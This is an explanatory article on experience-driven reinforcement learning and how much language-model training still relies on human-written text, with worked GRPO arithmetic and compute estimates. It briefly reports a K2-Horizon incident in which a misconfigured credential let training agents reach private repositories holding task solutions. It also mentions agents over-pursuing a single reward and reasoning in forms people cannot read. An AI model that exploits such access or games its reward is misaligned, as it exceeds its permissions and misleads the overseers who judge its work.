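# Experience-driven reinforcement learning and the shrinking role of human-written training data

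## What does it mean for an AI to learn from experience?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its abilities are stored in billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. For most of the technology's history, models were trained on text that people had written, such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, an automatic check or a judge scores the result, and the training program makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. The training data is then a record of what the model did and the results.

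In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that data of this second sort will eventually dwarf human-written text. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, so their prediction has received wide attention. It also matters for safety, because some precautions remove dangerous material from the text before a model trains on it. Whether those precautions remain useful depends on what "experience" means in practice and how much human work still goes into producing it.

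### How developers build a language model

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a fixed set of mostly human-written text, called a pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, its error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise that probability. If it rose to 0.3, the error would fall to about 1.20. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

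*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the complete recipe for one family of models, including the data. The corpus holds about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76 percent come from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs and nearly all the rest from code and mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04 percent.

"Mostly human-written" is becoming a less accurate description of pretraining data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining data with roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other models produced. The corpus for four of the six models totals 22 trillion tokens. Synthetic text is often based on human writing. For one of Olmo 3's mathematics collections, for instance, the developers had another model, Qwen3, rewrite mathematical web pages.

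The next phase is mid-training, a shorter run of the same next-token exercise on more selective data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages. Olmo 3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens. By the developers' own labels, about 58 billion of them are synthetic, consisting of reworked mathematics, quiz questions and written-out reasoning. Mid-training is partly meant to prepare the model to act as well as write. Pretraining "sees almost no agent interactions", according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), so developers now mix in transcripts of models using tools. K2-Horizon's mid-training, on 1.9 trillion tokens, includes such transcripts from its first stage. The model at the end of mid-training, before any RL, is called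 the base model.

The model next trains on worked demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a good response that the model learns to reproduce token by token. Human experts used to write many of these. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers gathered about 2.3 million demonstrations and took the reasoning in them largely from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Preference tuning then trained Olmo 3 to favour a strong model's answer over a weak model's answer to the same prompt.

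RL usually comes last, but K2-Horizon's largest model went through RL first and then a round of demonstrations to close gaps that testing had exposed. RL now covers a wide range of tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and ordinary chat, among others. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) writes that in the later stages of training, demonstrations teach form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with a verifiable reward teaches judgment. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test.

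### One update, with numbers

Suppose a model makes eight separate attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer. Each attempt, called a rollout, runs from the prompt to the final answer and includes any tool calls and their results. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.

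The training program subtracts that mean from every reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

- for a correct attempt, 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- for a wrong attempt, 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

It then changes the model to make every token in the two correct attempts more likely, with strength 0.75, and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, with strength 0.25. The total strength is the same in both directions, since 2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. These figures are relative strengths, not changes in probability. The learning rate, a separate setting, scales the whole step down (its peak was between two and ten millionths in K2-Horizon's runs), so a single update changes the model only slightly.

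This is Olmo 3's version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). K2-Horizon's developers also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here that is 0.433, so the two advantages would become +1.73 and −0.58. Olmo 3's developers leave out this division, as do the developers of Composer 2, a programming model from the company Cursor (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). They omit it because dividing by a small number inflates trivial differences in groups where the rewards hardly vary.

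The method gives every token in an attempt the same weight, so if a correct attempt includes unhelpful steps, the update reinforces those too. Developers rely on many problems and many attempts to average out this effect.

If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing when all eight succeed.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Total upward push |
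|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Under GRPO, learning concentrates on problems that the model solves some of the time, which is why *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a natural curriculum. The lack of learning from problems the model never solves seems to hurt performance. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct attempts correlated at −0.86 with relative test performance across training checkpoints. But a weaker model will also fail more often, so the correlation alone does not show which causes which.

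One way around the dead zone is to make more attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, the probability of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. With 128 attempts, the number K2-Horizon's developers used in their tool-use training, it is about 92 percent. Another way is to give partial credit, for example for the share of tests a program passes, so that eight failed attempts can still receive different scores. Neither method helps with a task on which the model makes no progress. RL of this kind needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, and today's language models gain that ability in the earlier, text-based stages of training.

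### What counts as experience

Silver and Sutton define experience as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". The eight rollouts fit this definition. The data includes both the model's actions and what the environment returned, in amounts that can be very unequal. In K2-Horizon's search training, where the model looks things up on the web, about 84 percent of the tokens in a rollout are text that the tools returned. The update skips those tokens, so instead of learning to predict them, the model learns which actions to take in light of them.

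Synthetic text, such as a rewritten web page or another model's solution to a problem, does not count as experience because it contains neither the learner's own actions nor their results. A model trained on it is learning by imitation, as it would be with human-written text.

An AI's experience can include people. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes its interactions with humans. They object more narrowly to reward based on a person's advance judgement, such as an expert's rating of a cake recipe that nobody has baked yet. If a user eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, that report is what they call a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence in the world.

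By that standard, much of today's RL only partly counts as learning from experience. The eight attempts at the mathematics problem are experience, but their reward depends on an answer that a person wrote beforehand. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that learns to match expert answers may inherit the experts' errors. Their idea of learning is also broader than the procedure above, because it includes an agent that adapts to feedback within a single conversation, with no change to its weights.

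### Where people enter training

People can shape a training run at five points: the corpus, the worked demonstrations, the tasks, the environments in which the model acts, and the graders or rewards. Developers can drop one of these and keep the other four.

Ettinger and colleagues trained a set of models called RL-Zero by going straight from the base model to RL. The "zero" refers to the missing demonstration stage. Training still relies on the corpus, the tasks and the graders. It also includes some demonstrations, because about 14 percent of the base model's mid-training data consists of instruction examples and written-out reasoning.

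Other systems combine human input and experience differently. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and, according to Silver and Sutton, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. Human demonstrations were about a thousandth of the total, but people had built the system that checked which proofs were valid. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go without any human games, though people still gave it the rules, which defined both its environment and how its games were scored.

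To set tasks for language models, people must supply far more than a rule book. Olmo 3's developers trained its reasoning version with RL on about 105,000 prompts, collected largely from existing public sets of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and chat problems. Models are also taking over some of the task writing. An automated pipeline produced the 5,600 office tasks for one of K2-Horizon's training runs, though people designed the pipeline and decided what sort of office work was worth practising.

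Human text can also re-enter training through the environment. K2-Horizon's search training gives the model access to the live web and about 26 million Wikipedia passages. During RL, an agent may therefore read a lot of human writing that nobody selected for a corpus.

Graders vary the most. For mathematics, Olmo 3 uses a short program that checks whether two expressions are equal. For open-ended chat, it uses another language model, Qwen3 32B, to score the quality of each reply from 0 to 1. Qwen3's standards come from its own training, which included human text. People also sometimes change the rewards during training. Cursor's developers watched Composer 2 during RL and added rewards for behaviour when they disliked what the model was doing. At one stage, for example, it began to leave long passages of reasoning in its code comments.

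Anyone who claims that a system used "no human data" therefore needs to specify which of the five places they mean, and whether human judgement is absent there or came in through another model.

### Why the difference matters for safety

A corpus exists before training starts, so developers can filter it first. The developers of Olmo 3 began with 252.6 billion web documents. Removing spam, adult sites, fragments and non-English text left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They also had a language model check the first page of each academic PDF for personal information, and then discarded 4.9 percent of that pool. A developer worried about dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, can add a filter for it. Classifiers do this filtering because there are too many documents for people to read, and they make mistakes. But the text doesn't change,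 so developers can run a better classifier over it before training, and outsiders can search it too if the corpus is public.

Developers cannot examine rollouts before training begins, because the model generates them as it trains. The rollouts for the five-hundredth update come from the model as it exists at about that update. But developers can examine the tasks, environments and graders in advance. They can also screen rollouts between generation and update, as they already do for technical faults. K2-Horizon's training program, for example, discards a whole group of attempts if an infrastructure failure hit any one of them. A safety screen at that point would have to work fast, because a single update in K2-Horizon's office-work run draws on 2,048 rollouts averaging roughly 27,000 to 36,000 tokens each, or 55 to 74 million tokens in total, and in the fully asynchronous runs the trainer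 takes in finished rollouts as they arrive.

*K2-Horizon* also describes an accident that no review of a corpus could have caught. The agents worked in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and the developers gave these a credential for the code-hosting site GitHub so that the agents could make more requests to it. By mistake, the credential also gave access to the developers' private repositories, where the agents could find solutions to their tasks. This opportunity came from a permission setting, not from the pretraining text or the wording of the tasks, and what it would add to the training data depended on what the agents tried.

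## Why do Silver and Sutton expect experience to replace human text?

Silver and Sutton expect experience to replace human text because they think human text can take AI only so far. In April 2025, they argued that developers have nearly used up the useful human text, that a system limited to imitating people cannot go far beyond them, and that the data an agent generates for itself gets better as the agent does. They expect the shift even though they concede that agents which learn from experience bring new safety risks.

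### Is the useful text running out?

Silver and Sutton write that developers have already consumed, or soon will consume, most of the useful text, meaning text that can still improve a strong agent. They also write that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science is close to its limit. They add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement for any of these claims.

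The research group Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. In 2024 it estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. It now expected the largest training runs to use all of that stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The forecast moved later partly because well-filtered web pages had turned out to train models about as well as books and other curated text.

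Published training recipes use far fewer than 300 trillion tokens. K2-Horizon's main corpus has 22 trillion, about 7 percent of that, and its developers relied heavily on synthetic text. The leading companies rarely disclose the size of their corpora, so they may be closer to the limit, but nobody has shown publicly that the text has run out. The narrower claim about useful text is harder to dismiss. Olmo 3's developers kept only about 4 percent of their web documents, but that mainly shows how far raw page counts overstate the supply, not how much good text remains unused.

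Silver and Sutton briefly reject synthetic text as a way around a shortage of human data, arguing that an agent will quickly outgrow "any static procedure" for generating data. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed, his former student and business partner, argues that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, so the method still depends on human experts. For example, to train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, you would first need people who knew what the right training data looked like. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

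Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators, and that this works well. Javed replied that teams of engineers built those simulators and fixed them whenever they failed to match real roads. He does not object to simulation, but he wants the agent to build its own simulator from experience and correct it when its predictions are wrong.

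That is a good argument about drones and roads, where a simulator leaves out friction, wear and other people. It is weaker for mathematics and code, where an automatic check can throw out bad synthetic problems. "Static" also describes developers' practice poorly, since they can switch to a stronger model to write the text whenever one appears. But something must have made that model stronger, and some synthetic text passes on what another model learned from experience. For example, Olmo 3's developers took many of their reasoning demonstrations from DeepSeek R1, and Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a success for RL.

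### What imitation can and can't reach

Silver and Sutton's second premise is that imitating people "in isolation" probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from existing human data. They accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level".

A model that imitates people can still outperform each of them. Suppose three people independently answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70 percent of the time. The majority answer is then right 78.4 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a model that learned to give it would be more accurate than any of the three. On questions that each person gets right only 30 percent of the time, however, the majority answer is right only 21.6 percent of the time. Pooling human answers therefore reduces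 accuracy when people share a mistake, which tends to be the case with discoveries.

The same limit applies when people judge the agent's proposals. If an expert scores each one before anyone tries it, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. In Silver and Sutton's historical example, an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton think an agent that can't do this will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

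### Does experience improve with the agent?

The third premise follows partly from how RL works. As a model improves, it starts to solve some of the problems on which all its attempts used to fail, and it can then learn from them. The text in a corpus, by contrast, stays the same however good the model becomes.

But a model learns nothing from problems it always solves, so a fixed set eventually runs out of useful problems, starting with the easiest. Self-generated data therefore keeps improving only if the tasks keep getting harder. In Go this happened automatically, because AlphaZero played against itself and so always had an opponent about as good as it was. Language models mostly depend on tasks prepared by people or by pipelines that people designed. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) summarises Sutton's complaint that today's RL environments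 are "human furnished playgrounds" for skills that people have chosen in advance.

Silver and Sutton admit that the game-playing systems never moved beyond closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Models trained on human text handle a much broader range of problems, but they lost the earlier systems' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton want agents that can do both, and they expect the real world to provide an endless supply of tasks.

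### The agents they have in mind

Such an agent would learn from one long stream of experience, whereas today's assistants mostly answer a question and start over. A health agent, for example, might track someone's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice to the trends. The long stream would let it learn from results that arrive late, such as whether an exercise plan worked.

An agent that learns from experience would also act on the world directly. A system that only exchanges text with people learns only what they tell it. Silver and Sutton describe agents that operate computers through the same screens people use, run code, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

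The agent's rewards would be grounded in measurements such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a material. But someone has to choose what to measure, and an agent can easily pursue a single number too far. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment and outputs one reward. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the network at first rewards only the number of steps walked. The agent keeps pushing for more walking, and the user reports being exhausted. Training then adjusts the network to give more weight to sleep and resting heart rate. The agent learns from thousands of sensor readings, while a few reports from the user correct the reward it pursues.

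Finally, an agent might not reason in human language. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation, and expect agents to find better ones, though they accept that this could make the agents harder to interpret. They also want agents to have a world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. The health agent would predict how recommending a gym or a health podcast would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and use those predictions to choose between them. When a prediction was wrong, the agent would correct the model.

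### Three claims in one prediction

Silver and Sutton's central prediction is that AI will come to improve mainly through experience, which will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". People can take this in three ways:

- The claim about quantity: most training compute and data will come from the agent's own experience.
- The claim about ability: most new abilities will come from experience and not from the pretraining corpus.
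- The claim about independence: agents will need little or no human-written text.

The word "dwarf" supports the claim about quantity. Each update in K2-Horizon's office-work training used 55 to 74 million tokens of rollouts, so matching a 22-trillion-token corpus would take roughly 300,000 to 400,000 updates of that size. That is a lot, but a developer with enough computing power could do it.

However, experience could easily exceed human text in volume and still teach the model less. Patel points out that a model trained on final outcomes learns about one bit per attempt, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the 2,048 rollouts in one of those updates would provide at most 2,048 bits of reward in total. In pretraining, every token comes with a correct answer.

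The three premises are about ability rather than quantity. Silver and Sutton make the claim about ability when they call experience the main "medium of improvement", and again in their abstract and conclusion, where they predict abilities beyond those of any human. This claim doesn't depend on the one about quantity, because a short RL run could supply the most important abilities, while a very long one could mostly refine abilities the model already had.

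Silver and Sutton never say that human text will become unnecessary. They come closest when they praise AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Elsewhere they keep several roles for human data. Their main example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs, and their reward scheme relies on "a small amount of human data" from users. They also write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation, and that technology includes models trained on trillions of tokens of human text.

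### Sutton's stronger position

Sutton himself goes beyond it. His September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, drew replies from across the field. Patel raised the view, held by most developers, that pretraining gives a model a good "prior", or starting knowledge, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from reward. Sutton disagreed. He said prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, so there has to be some way to check it. In RL, the reward provides that check. A language model has learned what a person would say next, but an ordinary conversation gives it no way to check whether it said the right thing.

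Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have a clear goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world "have to be learned."

Sutton's objection works against a base model on its own, but less well against one that then goes through RL. In the example of eight attempts at a mathematics problem, the checker compares the model's guesses with a known answer, which is the kind of test he asks for. The same would hold outside mathematics wherever a developer can measure the outcome.

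Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that methods which make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that in principle you can start with human knowledge and then scale up, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". His explanation, which he admitted was speculation, is that researchers get attached to the human knowledge and neglect the methods that scale. The pattern is suggestive, but it concerns how researchers behave and doesn't show that training a model on human text first harms its later learning.

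Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a course of action that takes time, such as flying to another city, but that the agent can treat as a single step when planning. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from Amii, the Canadian institute where Sutton works, describes a system in which every part learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps inventing new abstractions.

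The step sizes are meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network had already learned. If the same error signal reaches two weights with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, the first moves a thousand times as far as the second. If the second stores something the agent has long relied on, a single surprising event will barely change it. Sutton combines this with an algorithm called continual backprop, which regularly adds units with random weights so that the network always has new ones to learn with. Ordinary training uses random weights only at the start.

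OaK would also learn from much more than reward. When Patel asked whether a reward carries enough information to teach an agent a job, Sutton replied that the agent learns its world model from everything it senses. Language models are currently trained differently. In K2-Horizon's search training, for example, the update skips the tokens that tools returned, which show how the world responded. Patel says researchers have told him that the simplest fix, training the model to predict those tokens too, doesn't work very well.

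In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI research company, to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab focuses on learning from experience instead of large data sets and hopes to run an agent on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that current hardware can't run a trillion-weight network on 20 watts, because the memory alone would probably need more than that, but that it might be feasible in five to ten years. He also expects the new approach to perform worse than existing models before it performs better.

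Much of OaK is still a plan. Sutton said on the podcast that nobody in the field has yet built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed added, "at least not with self-discovered abstractions." The qualification is necessary because MuZero, a program from Silver's group at DeepMind, learned models of board games and Atari games and planned with them. Oak Lab's task is to do this for a world that nobody has simplified into a game.

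Silver has started a company too, leaving Google DeepMind in January 2026 to launch Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it is valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer of RL "superlearners". The valuation shows that investors will pay a great deal for a chance that Silver is right, but it is not evidence that he is, and investors have put far more money into companies that build language models.

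### Can pretraining do the work of evolution?

The best-known reply to Sutton's interview came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI. Sutton often points out that squirrels learn about the world without reading anything. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) responds with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. He argues that it couldn't run so soon if it had to start with random muscle movements and learn by trial and error. Evolution has already encoded most of this ability in its DNA. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on data from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution," a practical way to get a network with billions of weights to the point where RL can begin.

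Karpathy had seen agents fail to learn without pretraining. In a later interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*, he described an early OpenAI project to train agents to use a keyboard and mouse on web pages. The agents typed and clicked more or less at random, so they almost never earned a reward and had nothing to learn from, as when all eight attempts out of eight fail. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they start from a language model. This is the most concrete evidence in the dispute. Pretraining solved a problem that the methods of the time could not, though a better method of exploration might also have solved it.

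Karpathy also doubts that AlphaZero proves an agent can start from nothing. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and he considers it "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". AlphaZero beat AlphaGo, which had started from human games, and Sutton credits the absence of human knowledge. But Patel notes that AlphaZero also used much more computing power and a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. AlphaGo was also already better than any human player.

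Patel borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels are limited, but nobody could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. Patel also questions whether imitation and RL are so different. He sees token prediction as RL with one-token attempts, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted. Sutton rejects this because predicting a token doesn't change anything in the world, so the model never sees the results of an action. That difference is real, but it doesn't refute Patel's main point that imitation can get a model to the stage where it can learn from results.

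The comparison with evolution has a weakness, which Patel himself raised with Karpathy. DNA is far too small to list the connections in a brain. Patel puts the human genome at three gigabytes, though three billion letters at two bits each would come to only about 0.75 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Evolution must therefore pass on something more like a method for learning, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts.

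Karpathy accepted much of this. He thinks pretraining stores knowledge and, separately, builds a model's ability to solve problems and pick up patterns from the text in its context window. Only that ability resembles what evolution provides. He suspects that the stored knowledge holds models back by making them rely on what is already on the internet, and he would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Nobody yet knows how much knowledge a model could lose before it became worse at solving problems.

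Sutton says machines can inherit knowledge from other machines. People have to raise every child from the beginning, but a digital agent that has learned about the world can be the starting point for the next one. He told Patel that this would matter much more than learning from people. It would supply knowledge to every generation except the first, which would still need another way to start.

By 2026 Sutton and Javed had become more open to using prior knowledge. On the Sequoia podcast Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he stresses learning because everyone else neglects it. Javed accepted as much pretraining as developers like, and said that the "big disagreement" is about what happens afterward, when the weights stop changing. He still thinks Oak Lab's algorithms would have to be in place from the start of training, so existing models could not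 simply adopt them. He also expects the resulting agents to use human knowledge, and said that part of their experience would be encountering human culture and learning from it.

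## How far has training already moved to reinforcement learning?

Whether the claim about quantity already holds depends on what you count. RL probably used more computing power than pretraining in at least one widely used coding model. No leading developer publishes the figures that would show whether the same is true of general-purpose models. Pretraining still gives a model far more information than RL does, and developers are paying people for more training work than before, mainly to write tasks and grading rules.

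### The Composer models

The best public figures come from Cursor, which makes the Composer programming models. (SpaceX has since renamed Cursor Grok Build, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.) Cursor did 20 times as much RL for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Plushcap's summary of Cursor's announcement. The consultancy Digital Applied adds that Composer 1.5's post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, took more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that compute went to RL, then the RL for Composer 1 took at least about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining.

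Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large dataset, mostly code. Most of the compute went to sequences of 32,000 tokens. Cursor then raised the length to 256,000 and finished the phase with a short round of training on demonstrations.

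Cursor then trained the model with RL in simulated coding sessions, using the same tools that customers use. It never trained on the same prompt twice, and it chose harder problems as the run went on. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward also applied to the summaries, so the model learned to write useful ones.

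Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) quotes a post by Cursor's Lee Robinson, who said that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5. On CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3, against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. The gain on public tests was less consistent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it and 73.0 when Moonshot did. Much of the extra compute seems to have gone into fitting the model to the kind of work Cursor's users do.

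Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same copy of Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, 85 percent of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". That figure covers both continued pretraining and RL, and Cursor has not published the split.

If Kimi K2.5 accounts for the other 15 percent of the compute, RL's share would be below half only if continued pretraining took more than 35 percent. That is 2.3 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Moonshot pretrained the previous version, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so Cursor would have needed at least 36 trillion, most of them code. By comparison, K2-Horizon's entire main corpus is 22 trillion tokens. If Cursor's continued pretraining had used as much compute as Kimi K2.5's original training, RL would still have taken 70 percent of the total.

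Cursor doesn't say whether the 70 percent counts arithmetic operations or hours of chip time, and the two can differ a lot. To estimate training costs, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining runs at 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and RL at only 5 to 20 percent. RL is slower because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which leaves chips partly idle.

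Suppose RL took 70 percent of Composer 2.5's chip time at 10 percent of peak speed, and next-token training took the other 30 percent at 25 percent of peak. RL would then have done a little under half of the arithmetic (7 units against 7.5). If continued pretraining was small, so that RL took nearly all of the 85 percent, its share of the arithmetic would be about 69 percent at the same speeds. RL probably took most of the compute, whether measured by chip time or by arithmetic, but the 85 percent figure alone doesn't prove it.

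Cursor also added more compute of its own to Composer 2.5 than to Composer 2. It added about 5.7 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, up from about three times for Composer 2.

### What is known about general-purpose models

A company that starts from someone else's pretrained model and specialises in code is an unusual case. Most figures for general-purpose models are estimates, and some are very low. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that post-training compute was under 5 percent of pretraining compute for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and around 5 percent for Qwen in early 2026. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) Kourabi and Patel think Google did more post-training for Gemini 3, though still little compared with other labs.

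OpenAI went further in that direction. Kourabi and Patel report that it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so post-training drove 18 months of progress. RL made up only a small fraction of total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). If both are right, a modest amount of RL made a large difference to the models' abilities. That supports the claim about ability and is a reason not to judge it by compute shares.

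An estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, falls between these figures and Cursor's. *RL Environments* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the model's first phase of RL took about 6.1 × 10²³ operations and cost roughly $1 million. Pretraining takes about six operations per active weight per token, so Kimi K2, a model of similar design with 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens, would have needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's first RL phase used about a fifth as many operations as Kimi K2's pretraining.

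xAI said it used 10 times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported. A multiple like this reveals little without a starting point. If RL for Grok 3 had taken 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase would bring it to 20 percent. If it had taken 10 percent, the increase would bring it level with a pretraining run of the same size.

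Later releases from the same company, now called SpaceXAI, are mixed evidence of a shift to RL. In August 2026, the company named longer training on an AI-generated reasoning dataset as one of the main improvements in Grok 4.6, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That training came before demonstrations and RL. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of recorded interactions between developers and coding agents before adding RL. Learning to predict the actions in those recordings is still imitation because Grok did not take them, even though the recordings closely resemble experience.

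RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured against the final training run or against all research and development. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and about 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. RL could therefore dominate a final run and still be a small part of a company's research compute, unless it also made up much of the experiments. No public figure shows how much of the experimental compute went to RL.

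The leading companies have shown little sign of filling these gaps. For instance, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists that family's training data and methods as undisclosed. RL's share of compute has clearly risen since 2024, and at Cursor it probably exceeds half. Whether it does in any frontier general-purpose model is unknown.

### How much a model learns from a reward

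In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined how much information a model could gain from training, rather than how much compute the developer used. He concluded that the move to RL had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

Information here means surprise. If a model gave an event probability p, learning that it happened provides −log₂ p bits. An event with probability one half provides 1 bit, and one the model was certain of provides none.

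In pretraining, identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone can still learn about 11 bits from the next token. Ord estimates that this falls to around 3 bits for most of pretraining, once the model can also use the preceding text. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token.

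An RL attempt might run to 10,000 tokens and end with a mark of right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the mark provides an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. At a success rate of 50 percent, this is 1 bit. At 1 percent, a success provides 6.64 bits but happens only about once in a hundred attempts. Each failure provides only 0.0145 bits, because the model was expected to fail. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

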